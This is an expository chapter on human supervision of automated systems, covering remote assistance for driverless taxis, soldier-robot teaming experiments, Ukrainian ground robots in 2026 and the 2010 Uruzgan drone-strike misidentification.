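A display of uncertainty addresses wrong advice more directly, because it shows the supervisor which advice to check. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested one in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that advised them on icing. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. The pilots who saw the estimate had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

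Such a display helps only if the aid's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about nine times in ten when it shows 90% confidence. An aid that shows 90% confidence when it makes its worst mistakes would direct the supervisor's attention away from them.

A designer can also leave more of the decision with the operator. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. The 2014 meta-analysis suggested that people recover better from a failure if they have been choosing the actions themselves, but it did not find a level that gave the benefits of automation without drawbacks.

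Bainbridge's own, simpler suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or to have them practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She thought that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators would get the least practice in ordinary work. If the supply robot makes five runs a day and needs help on one run in 200, its supervisor will take over about once every 40 days. Driving one run a week by hand would give her more than five times as much practice, but a normal run would not prepare her for the faults that make the robot stop.

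## Arrangements between remote control and supervision

Many systems divide control in ways that neither teleoperation nor supervisory control fully describes. A person and a computer can steer the same vehicle at once or take turns. A remote helper can also respond to a driverless taxi's request for guidance without driving the taxi or watching the rest of its journey.

### Steering together and taking turns

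In shared control, the person and the machine command the same motion at the same time. In *Telesystems*, the slides for a chapter of her robotics textbook, Murphy (2019) writes that the person usually makes the deliberate decisions and the robot supplies the fast reactions. *Robotics Through Science Fiction* compares this to riding a horse, where the rider sets the speed and the horse works out where to put its feet.

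The simplest way to combine two commands is a weighted average:

steering = *w* · human command + (1 − *w*) · machine command

Suppose a tree is in front of the supply robot. The driver steers 20 degrees left to avoid it, while the computer steers 20 degrees right. If *w* is 0.5, the robot goes straight and hits the tree, although either command alone would have been safe.

Guarded motion avoids this problem. The robot obeys the operator until it detects a set condition, such as an obstacle within a metre, and then limits her commands. But this makes the robot's behaviour harder to interpret. If she pushes the joystick forward and the robot doesn't move, the wheels may be stuck, or the computer may be braking for an obstacle outside the camera's view.

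In traded control, the person and the machine take turns. The supply robot might drive itself along the track and hand over to its operator at the ford. Murphy's example is a 1995 trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego by Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab, which steered itself about 98% of the way. People took over for parts such as getting on and off the interstate.

NavLab's human driver was in the car and could see the traffic before taking over, but a remote operator may have to take over without that preparation. Murphy describes the crash of DarkStar, an American drone with a seven-second communication lag and a display better suited to engineers diagnosing faults than to pilots. Even experts could not have taken control in time. She recommends always including teleoperation for debugging and retrieving a robot, but relying on it as a backup only if the designers have planned a smooth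 transfer of control.

### What remote staff can do for a driverless car

The engineering standards body SAE International distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant gives information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) also describes "event-based remote driving", a form of traded control in which a person drives past one difficulty and then hands the task back to the vehicle.

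In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026) and the other six replied by letter, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* adds figures from later correspondence:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Reported link delay (mostly one-way) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Median of 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
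| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, move the car a short distance; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
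| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |

Waymo also has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training. Tesla is the only one of the seven that reported letting staff drive the car directly, and it limits the car's speed, which makes delay easier to manage. With a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph, or 8 metres at 60 mph, before the driver sees the effect of a command.

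In a typical request described in Motional's letter, the car stops and sends a helper a proposed plan with information about the situation. The helper, who can see through the exterior cameras but not into the cabin, approves the plan or suggests another. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if its software determines that the manoeuvre is safe. Zoox's helpers can also see and hear what the car's sensors detect, and see its planned actions.

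Remote assistance is not quite supervisory control, because the helper may not monitor the vehicle at all. Waymo's agents wait in a pool for the next request from any car, and usually spend only seconds on each. They mainly perform one of Sheridan's five supervisory functions, intervention, and only when the car's software requests it. If the software misidentifies something with high confidence, it may not send a request, and no remote agent will look. Zoox's staff do monitor its fleet, but they give guidance only on request.

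### How many cars and how many requests

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Human Progress (2026) reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though they have since relaxed the rule.

Staffing figures alone cannot show how often agents help Waymo's cars, so the ratio is weaker evidence than it seems for Human Progress's claim that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. Waymo's fleet drove about four million miles a week, or 23,800 miles an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a break could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one every 2.8 miles. If they were busy only 5% of the time, they would give one every 57 miles.

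All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help. Waymo said only that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

California's new reporting rules will only partly fill this gap. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped reports of every "disengagement" of the automated system because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must instead report when a car stops in a traffic lane and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely. This requirement doesn't cover a car that blocks a lane for several minutes and then leaves on a remote assistant's advice.

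A single event can make many cars need help at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The paper does not report how many of the cars were waiting for remote advice. But if 700 cars requested help at the same time and each answer took a minute, 70 agents would need ten minutes to answer them all. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

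### Where advice becomes driving

Under California's April 2026 rules, remote drivers need a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driver's licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have no penalty points for negligent driving. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so staff can work abroad. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines.

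The boundary between remote driving and remote assistance is less clear in practice. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time. That task includes steering, braking, planning manoeuvres, and recognising and classifying objects. A remote assistant who tells a car whether an object is a school bus is arguably performing part of it, although the same rules allow assistants to provide "information or advice".

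The companies reply that their software remains in charge because it can reject a helper's suggestions. The safety researcher Philip Koopman is unconvinced, and argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the important question is whether the car and its helper are safe together. Whether the helper is called a driver makes little difference if the car reliably catches the helper's mistakes, but if it does not, a wrong answer from the helper can be as dangerous as a steering error.

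### Joining a scene midway

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, drove past a stopped school bus after a remote agent wrongly answered its question about the bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. The empty Waymo car, coming from the other direction, stopped as the law required and sent the agent, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent answered, but there was no crash.

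A driver on the street would have seen the bus slow down and the arms swing out. An agent who joins after the car has stopped has to reconstruct the scene:

1. **The car's position.** She has to work out where the car is, which way each camera faces and where the bus is in relation to the car.
2. **The question.** She has to find the object that the software is asking about and understand why it matters.
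3. **The present state.** She has to check both the lights and the arms. A flashing light may be dark when she looks.
4. **The preceding events.** She has to learn that the car stopped for the bus. If she sees only other cars driving past, she may think the bus is parked.
5. **The local rule.** She has to know that oncoming traffic must stop too.
6. **The effect of her answer.** She has to know that "No" may release the car.
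7. **Changes since she looked.** She has to consider whether a child may have stepped into the road.

Participants in takeover experiments had at least been watching the automation before it failed, whereas a remote assistant may never have seen the car or the street before and has only seconds to respond. Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which may discourage them from taking a second look. It also certifies them for each type of request and retrains them every six months, which should help them recognise common situations quickly.

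The NTSB has not reported what the agent saw or why she answered "No", so nobody outside the investigation can say which step failed. Markey's office suggested that a slow connection might have contributed, but that seems unlikely if the delay was close to Waymo's usual 150 milliseconds, because the bus was standing still with its arms out. In remote advice, the time a helper needs to understand the scene usually matters far more than the signal delay.

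The question may have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on driverless cars that stop in unsafe places, argues that designers must formalise remote guidance so that a vehicle can interpret it unambiguously. Separate questions about the bus and its stop arms, each with a "cannot tell" option, would be a first step.

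The incident also shows a weakness in the claim that cars will reject bad advice. This check can work when the car detects the danger well. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because it detected an approaching cyclist. But a car requests a person's help to classify something when its software is uncertain, so the software is poorly equipped to check the answer. Checking the path for obstacles would not catch the mistake either, since passing a school bus can be illegal even when the lane is clear.

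Stopping first gives the helper more time. In the simulator used for *Introducing ROADS* (2025), cars approached road works at about 120 kilometres per hour, and the helper could see 200 metres ahead, a distance a car at that speed covers in six seconds. But a stopped car can block a fire engine or a railway crossing, and *When Stopping Fails* discusses incidents in which emergency workers had to call for remote assistance or disable the car themselves.

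### Is remote control only a stage on the way to autonomy?

Many engineers expect the need for remote help to disappear. Shi and colleagues report that researchers see remote operation as a "bridging technology" for systems that cannot yet handle every situation. The case for this view is strong because each request shows something the car cannot do, and the helper's answer gives engineers an example for training the software. Once they fix the problem, they can update every car in the fleet. Companies also have good reason to eliminate requests, which add to wage bills and delay passengers.

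Some evidence suggests that this is happening. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by early 2026. The company credits improvements in changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These shares do not establish that the total number of requests fell, but they are consistent with Waymo's statement that its requests per mile have fallen.

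A rapid fall in requests per mile would not necessarily eliminate the helpers, because the distance driven may also grow. If the rate halves each year while the distance doubles, the number of requests stays the same. The world's commercial robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). The remaining requests may also become harder and, as in Bainbridge's irony, helpers will have fewer easy ones to practise on as engineers automate the routine cases.

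In his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, argues against three "myths" about autonomy. The myth of linear progress is that machines advance along a single path from direct human control through remote control to autonomy. The myth of replacement is that machines take over human jobs one for one, and the myth of full autonomy is that they can work entirely on their own.

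Mindell sees a recurring pattern in which autonomous systems become less autonomous when they enter real human environments. One of his main examples is the Predator drone. In Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017), he says that its designers originally imagined it flying without human help, but that it came to need hundreds of people.

Driverless taxis are strong evidence against that pattern as a general rule. Companies first tested them with a person in the driver's seat, then removed that person. By March 2026, paid services without a safety driver were operating in more than 20 cities. Waymo's cars are fully autonomous within their service areas, if that means driving through ordinary traffic without a person steering or continuously watching. People still choose the system's goals and build the infrastructure around it, as Mindell could point out, but this is also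 true of a lift, so it is weak evidence of how much a machine can do alone.

His objection to linear progress holds up better. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, so its cars went straight from a driver on board to remote advice. Tesla keeps remote driving as a last resort for cars that normally drive themselves. Remote driving may even become more useful as cars lose their manual controls, because a police officer cannot drive a car without them out of the way. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that US regulators cleared the way for such cars in July 2026.

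Seventy remote agents serve 3,000 taxis, so most of the driving work has gone, but some of a driver's other duties remain. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, according to the NTSB. Better driving would make such calls rarer, but someone would still have to deal with the police, injured people and worried passengers.

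Murphy's argument does not depend on how good automation becomes. She distinguishes a "taskable agent", which people send to do a job and report back, from a machine for "remote presence", which lets a person see and act somewhere else. Teleoperation is a workaround for what a taskable agent cannot yet do, but it is the goal of remote presence. A doctor who examines a distant patient through a robot wants to be involved, and would gain little from a robot that made the visit without her.

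Mindell's experience with the undersea robot Jason illustrates remote presence. In *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (2015), an excerpt from his book, he compares Jason to a telescope because people looked through it. Its control room on the ship had space for ten or twenty scientists, engineers and others, who discussed the sea floor as they watched. When someone bumped his chair, he would briefly believe the robot had hit a rock. He attributes this feeling of presence to the group's conversation as well as the pictures, and says crewed submarines could never replicate it.

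Automation was useful even there. A computer on the ship could hold Jason at a constant depth, which left the pilot freer to explore. Even if a better autopilot took over all the steering, the scientists might still want to stay in the room. But if they only needed a map of a known area, they could send a robot to survey it and look at the results later.

The same machine can therefore serve either purpose. Soldiers waiting for water only need the supply robot to arrive, so driving it remotely is a workaround that better automation could remove. If they later send the robot to find out what is at the edge of the wood, someone will want to look through its camera and decide where to look next.

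## Soldiers and robots as teams: who looks, who steers, and how many robots

The operator of a supply robot working near enemy soldiers has problems that a driverless taxi's remote helper does not. Enemy soldiers hide from the robot's camera, interfere with its radio link and try to destroy it. They may also shoot at the operator, who is often in a vehicle or cellar within range of their weapons. The operator rarely sees enough alone, so soldiers with other cameras have to help piece the scene together.

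### What an opponent changes

In wartime, an ambush party can take cover when it hears the robot's motors. A picture of an empty track is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than in peacetime, when the hazard may be a fallen branch that stays where it fell.

The opponent also decides when the robot will need attention. Suppose the operator can first make out an attacking drone at 200 metres and it flies at 20 metres per second. She has 10 seconds to notice it and react. If she supervises five robots and looks at each robot's picture for three seconds in turn, each picture goes unwatched for 12 seconds at a time, so a drone can appear and strike before she looks again.

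Jamming tends to be worst near the enemy. A jammer drowns the operator's commands in noise, and over open ground a radio signal weakens roughly with the square of the distance. At the robot, therefore:

noise ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

If the operator's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful and 12 kilometres apart, the commands and the noise are equally strong when the robot is halfway between them. When the robot is ten kilometres from the operator and two from the jammer, the noise is 25 times as strong as the commands. The video goes to the operator's receiver, which is 12 kilometres from the jammer, so she may still see through the camera after the robot has stopped responding to her commands. Hills and trees change these figures. Radio noise does not affect an optical fibre, but a fibre can snag and break.

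### Steering a robot while guarding a vehicle

In the 2000s the US Army expected many robot operators to ride in armoured vehicles and have other work to do as well. *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier Robot Teaming* (Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues, 2008) summarised a five-year Army programme on how well people could operate robots while doing that other work.

In an experiment by Chen and Joyner, participants acted as a gunner and searched for targets around their own vehicle while responding to radio messages. At the same time, they either had no robot, monitored one, sent one from waypoint to waypoint, or steered one by hand. The more demanding the robot task, the fewer of these targets they found, and the decline was nearly linear.

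People who steered the robot by hand, however, found more targets through its camera than people who let it drive itself, probably because steering kept their eyes on the camera image. Barnes and colleagues considered this trade-off unacceptable because these operators missed threats close to the vehicle they were sitting in.

Chen and Terrence then gave the gunner a belt with eight vibrating points that showed the direction of a possible target. The share of targets that participants correctly identified rose from 52% to 84%. Adding a visual cue made no difference for most participants. In a separate field study, people could still use such vibrations in a military vehicle bouncing over rough terrain.

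In a later version of the gunnery experiment, the cueing system was only 60% reliable. For some people it mostly missed targets, and for others it mostly gave false alarms. Neither fault was worse overall. People who were confident that they could control their attention did relatively well with the system that missed targets, because they kept looking for themselves, but they tended to disregard the one that gave false alarms. Less confident people showed the opposite pattern. A single alarm threshold for every gunner will therefore suit some of them badly.

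The programme also tested adaptive automation. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, a computer aid that recognised targets in a drone's pictures switched on when the operator had failed to notice changes on her map. This worked better than leaving the aid on throughout or having no aid.

### Who makes a good operator

Spatial ability, such as skill at imagining a scene from another direction, mattered in all of the programme's multitasking experiments. An operator has to change viewpoint each time she looks up from the picture from the robot to her own surroundings, and people who scored high on spatial ability apparently did this more easily.

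It also predicted target detection in a simulated route reconnaissance by Chen, Durlach and colleagues (2008). Neither a lower video frame rate nor a 250-millisecond lag in the steered robot significantly affected detection. The lag could still impair steering, since a quarter of a second matters far more for getting past a gatepost than for spotting a soldier 50 metres away.

In *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability*, Chen, Drexler and colleagues (2008) separated steering from the other demands on an operator. Sixty-four students, some of them from the US Military Academy, took a ground robot through a simulated town on four missions of up to 20 minutes. On two missions they steered it with a joystick, and on the other two it followed a planned route. On half the missions, an automatic aid listed possible targets. Some participants also had to watch four gauges, listen for a radio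 call sign, or both.

A version of Endsley's freeze method tested participants' knowledge of the situation four times per mission. Participants answered significantly better and rated their workload lower when the robot drove itself. Those with high spatial ability also answered better.

Whether people steered the robot or it drove itself made no significant difference to the share of targets they identified at the four checkpoints. The aid mattered there mainly for people who also had a radio to listen to, who identified about 90% of the targets with the aid and 82% without it. People without a radio identified 86% with the aid and 89% without it. Between checkpoints, people who were confident in their ability to control their attention spotted more threats when they steered, while less confident people spotted more when the robot drove itself.

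Taking the steering away therefore improved understanding of the situation in general, but it did not help everyone see more. The participants had about 45 minutes of training and faced no danger, so the experiment cannot show how experienced soldiers would divide their attention under fire.

### Two operators with different views

Another part of the programme, at the University of Central Florida, consisted of seven simulation studies of reconnaissance in an Iraqi city. In the most extreme cases, two-person teams outperformed single operators by nearly 200%. Two people working independently would be expected to achieve about 100% more than one, so the best teams gained something from cooperating. These extreme cases don't show how large the usual gain was.

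Some teams had both a drone and a ground robot. When the partners could see each other's pictures, they coordinated and performed significantly better than when they could only exchange text. This agrees with the experiment by Kenan and colleagues in which pairs with a shared display knew more and talked less. But when partners could also hand over control of their cameras, performance fell and workload rose, at worst to the level of the teams that had only text.

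Barnes and colleagues attribute this to the difference between aerial and ground views. A person used to seeing a street from the ground may not recognise it from above, and now has to point the camera as well. Brief training in how the two views correspond improved operators' performance, and the trained operators also scored higher on standard tests of spatial ability. Spatial skill therefore depends at least partly on practice, so an army can train operators as well as select them.

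One person with several views did not get the same benefit. In the route reconnaissance, participants who had a drone, a self-driving robot and a robot they had to steer mostly relied on just one of the three. They chose the drone three times as often as the self-driving robot, although they found targets equally well with either one alone.

### Why the limits differ

The Army's unmanned combat demonstration, reported in 2003, tested how many armed reconnaissance vehicles one soldier could control. According to the 2006 review by Chen and colleagues, a soldier could control several in calm conditions but only one during an attack. The soldiers used tactics meant for manned vehicles because nobody had yet developed any for expendable unmanned ones.

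Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found a far higher limit for missiles. Participants redirected missiles in flight at a slow or fast pace while messages interrupted them. Their performance began to fall when they had more than 16 missiles, according to a 2010 review by Chen and colleagues.

Later trials of robotic combat vehicles used more than one operator per vehicle. At Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, soldiers in the back of modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled converted armoured carriers. Two soldiers controlled each carrier, one driving and the other operating the sensors and the weapon. The Army held a larger trial at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022.

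| Setting | The operator's part | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic combat vehicles, 2020 | Drive, or search and aim | One half |
| Unmanned combat demonstration, under attack | Control an armed ground vehicle | 1 |
| Unmanned combat demonstration, calm | The same | Several |
| Missiles | Choose new targets, answer messages | 16 |
| Air traffic control | Direct aircraft that pilots fly | 17 |

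Most of the difference comes from how much each machine needs from its operator. A missile steers itself through empty air and needs a person only when its target changes, whereas a ground vehicle has to get around ditches, walls and trees, and somebody must also search the surroundings. In the fan-out formula, an attack shortens the time each robot can manage alone, and it can do this to all of them at once.

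The studies also applied different standards. Under time pressure, the missile operators often redirected a missile that was good enough rather than the best one available, and still completed the mission. A similar compromise with an armed vehicle in a street might leave a threat unseen. None of these numbers is a general human limit, and it would be a serious mistake for an army to plan for 16 ground robots per soldier based on the missile study.

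The ratio is also a poor measure of a robot's value. A robotic combat vehicle that needs two operators saves no labour compared with a two-person vehicle, but it keeps both people away from where the enemy is most likely to shoot.

### Ukraine's ground robots in 2026

Ukraine has more experience with teams of soldiers and robots than any laboratory. Its ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, or one every 1.8 minutes, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) gives an average of one every three and a half minutes up to 20 August, with more than 100,000 missions in all.

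Few of these missions involve shooting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of tasks are deliveries or evacuations, and 2% are combat. InternetUA's *Наземні роботизовані комплекси змінюють логістику і тактику сучасного бою* (2026) quotes the National Guard's commander as saying that its robots delivered 1,477 tonnes of cargo and evacuated 113 wounded soldiers between the start of the year and early June.

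Ukrainian crews vary, but one soldier usually steers from a shelter while others plan the route, maintain the robot or load it. Many crews at the front also fly a small drone overhead, which shows the driver things the robot's low camera cannot, such as what is around the next bend or a crater beside the wheels. The American participants also preferred having an aerial view, although their drone did not help them find more targets. Finding a passable route is a different task, however, and nobody has published a comparison of Ukrainian crews with and without a drone.

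Officers in Ukraine's Third Army Corps say robots have given the officer who coordinates a battle a shared, live picture of it. Bidochko reports that this officer can now direct units without waiting for approval through the hierarchy. The Florida experiments suggest that shared pictures help. The officers' account supports this, but any benefit could also come from the change in who may give orders.

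A mission near Pokrovsk in March 2026 shows how long a crew may have to operate a robot. Commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a Bizon robot about 12 kilometres to fetch a wounded soldier. The round trip took 12 hours. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which its pilot steers into the target by watching its camera feed, hit the robot, and the crew briefly lost communication with it, but the soldier survived.

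The average speed was 2 kilometres an hour, far below the 10–15 that most robots at the front can reach. Laboratory missions of 20 minutes provide little guidance on how well an operator sees, remembers and decides at the end of such a day.

Andrii Kopach commands a National Guard battalion of ground robots. In *Від 15 місій до 3–4*, a report from August 2026, he says that a robot near Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions, then eight or nine, and now lasts three or four. He blames mines, FPV drones that trail an optical fibre and so resist jamming, and Russian crews whose only job is to hunt robots.

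If the risk is the same on every mission, the chance of losing a robot on each one is one divided by its average life in missions. That chance has risen from about 7% (1 ÷ 13.5) to 29% (1 ÷ 3.5). Commanders accept such losses when the alternative is to send people. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed before a seventh brought him back on a 64-kilometre mission. The soldiers in the American demonstration used tactics for crewed vehicles and did not think of robots as losses they could accept to spare people.

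### Twenty kilometres along a scanned route

Mukhina (2026) reported in late November, in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, that a robot had covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, while its crew was free to watch for mines and drones. Kopach's unit, the Lava regiment of the National Guard's Khartiia corps, had given its own account a month earlier, which the Kharkiv news site Обʼєктив quotes in *На Харківському напрямку НРК вперше виконав місію під управлінням ШІ* (2026).

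The regiment says the mission was a delivery under combat conditions near Kharkiv. First, a special ground robot drove the route and built a three-dimensional model of it using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The delivery robot then followed the model. Its cameras recognised the road, its edges and any obstacles, and its software chose the manoeuvres. The operator could correct the path and set the speed for each stretch. The robot drove 93% of the 20 kilometres by itself, and the operator steered it for the remaining 1.4 kilometres.

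The regiment says that driving by hand demands hours of concentration and that any mistake can end the mission. Kopach said the operator is changing from a driver into a dispatcher who intervenes only where necessary. He wants one dispatcher to eventually handle several robots, and Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) also reports this as a goal rather than something the regiment has done.

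The 93% figure is for one route. InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026) summarises a later interview in which Kopach explained that the operator had taken over at dense vegetation. He said the software can so far cover only 20–30% of typical routes on average because of difficult terrain and barriers.

The scan also adds risk, because one robot has to cross the dangerous ground before the other can set out. At the loss rate near Kupiansk, the chance of both getting through would be about half (0.71 × 0.71). One scan can serve many deliveries, which lowers the added risk per delivery, but the model becomes less reliable with every new crater and mine.

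The regiment called the mission the first of its kind. According to *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026), the robot maker Tencore makes a similar claim about that route, which its own software drove with the Achilles brigade. In an interview published on 11 November, the company had said only that its first combat mission, in the summer, was "maybe" the world's first.

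### Does the crew see more when the robot drives?

The regiment's reasons for automating agree with the American finding that steering uses up attention needed elsewhere. They also agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that students answered questions about the situation better when the robot drove itself. But neither the regiment nor the press has published how many drones or mines the regiment's operators noticed with and without the software, and the laboratory results are mixed.

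In Chen and Joyner's experiment, people saw less through the robot's camera when the robot drove itself, probably because they gave the freed attention to their gunnery. A Lava operator with no other duty might well use that attention to look for drones, as Kopach intends. The benefit could disappear if a commander gives her a second robot or a radio to answer.

It may also diminish over time. At 10–15 kilometres an hour, a 20-kilometre route takes between 80 minutes and two hours. An operator who steers stays busy throughout, while one who only watches for a rare attack soon passes the half-hour limit on vigilance that Bainbridge described. She may then have to take over at a thicket with little feel for how the robot has been handling.

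The Ukrainians also expect the software to keep the robot moving when the link fails, and the operator to look for drones through the robot's camera, but the operator can do this only while the link works. During an interruption, the robot may drive on with nobody watching, unless an overhead drone with its own working link still has it in view.

The Army's limit of one robot per soldier under attack has not really been tested in Ukraine, because Lava's operator supervised only one. Kopach expects robots to evacuate the wounded next. An operator with several supply robots can leave one under a tree while she deals with another, but she cannot leave a robot carrying a wounded soldier waiting for long.

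## Seeing and misjudging a battlefield from a distance

Operators must still identify what they detect through a sensor, and in war a mistake can kill people. In February 2010, an American drone crew watched a convoy in Afghanistan for more than three hours, and people along the chain of command mistook the civilians in it for fighters. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defence system mistook two allied aircraft for missiles and shot them down, one over Kuwait and one over Iraq. Some critics of remote warfare blame distance for errors like the one in Afghanistan, because they think a screen makes killing feel unreal.

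### The convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a dozen American special forces soldiers were near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province. About 5.5 kilometres to the north, more than 30 civilians were travelling in two SUVs and a pickup. They included shopkeepers, students, several women and as many as four children under six, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a condensed newspaper reconstruction.

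The soldiers could not see the convoy. A Predator drone filmed it in infrared, and the drone's crew in Nevada described the video to the soldiers by radio. In Florida, a team of video analysts called screeners watched the same video and typed messages to the crew. The soldiers learned of the screeners' findings only if the crew passed them on. American eavesdroppers also heard talk of a Taliban force gathering for an attack, but the soldiers could not confirm that any of the speakers were in the convoy.

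An aircraft crew became suspicious at 5:08, when they saw two of the drivers flash their headlights. Six minutes later, the soldiers' radio operator reported that their commander intended to destroy the vehicles. The commander had to identify weapons and an imminent threat before he could order a strike.

The geographer Derek Gregory pieced together what people saw and said from the military investigation's transcripts and interviews. His account, Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, shows how reports changed on their way to the soldiers:

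| Time | What the screeners reported or the crew saw | What the crew told the soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 | Screeners: one child, then two | "Two possible children" |
| 5:41 | Crew: movement in the back of the pickup, which looked like a struggle | "Potential use of human shields" |
| 7:10 | Screeners: the convoy is leaving, and is too far away to be outflanking the soldiers | Nothing |
| About 7:38 | Screeners: two possible children and no women | The children are in their "early teens" |

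The crew questioned sightings of children much more than sightings of rifles. When the camera showed no weapons, the pilot suggested that the men were hiding them under their clothes. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the camera operator took this as a sign that they were Taliban.

Neither inference was sound. An observation should change the odds that a group is hostile as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if they are fighters ÷ chance if they are civilians)

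Devout civilians and Taliban fighters both pray at dawn, so the ratio is close to 1 and the prayer is almost no evidence. Suppose the camera would show a rifle in 60% of groups of fighters and 30% of groups of civilians. Seeing a rifle then doubles the odds of hostility (0.6 ÷ 0.3), and not seeing one must lower them, here by about 43% (0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.57). The crew treated both results as grounds for suspicion, so neither could have cleared the travellers.

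The screeners also misread the video, counting 21 men of military age and no women. A military lawyer who watched the feed called its resolution "fairly poor", but it was clear enough to show where the convoy was going. After two fighter jets flew over at about 6:50, the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The screeners, who were also following the route on a digital map, concluded that the convoy was leaving, but the drone crew kept looking for roads that would bring it back towards the soldiers.

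Messages also became more alarming as they moved through the chain of command. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, under an informal category for fights that might happen. By the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it described troops already in contact with the enemy. One crew reported that it was responding to trucks "with heavy weapons", though nobody had seen any.

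People disagreed about how soon the convoy might arrive. At the command post in Kandahar, a soldier measured 12.8 kilometres between the convoy and the troops. The ground commander thought it could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, another officer estimated 35 to 45 minutes, and a helicopter pilot estimated about three hours. Earlier that morning the vehicles had rarely exceeded 16 kilometres an hour. At that speed they would have needed 48 minutes even in a straight line. To meet the commander's estimate, they would have had to average 38 to 51 kilometres an hour.

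A colonel at Bagram, the next headquarters up, pressed Kandahar for a strike because he believed the convoy was approaching Khod. He had not consulted a map, and he later admitted missing the symbol on the video that showed the direction of movement.

The lawyer in Kandahar saw no hostile act or intent in the same video. Officers there decided to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The ground commander did not know about this plan, and the officers did not know that he was about to order an attack. He later insisted he had told them, but investigators could not check this because their transcripts of his reports ended at 6:50.

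Shortly before nine, two other helicopters fired on the convoy. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, the crews stopped after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present. The Americans counted 15 or 16 men killed and 12 people wounded. Village elders said that 23 people had died, including boys aged three and four.

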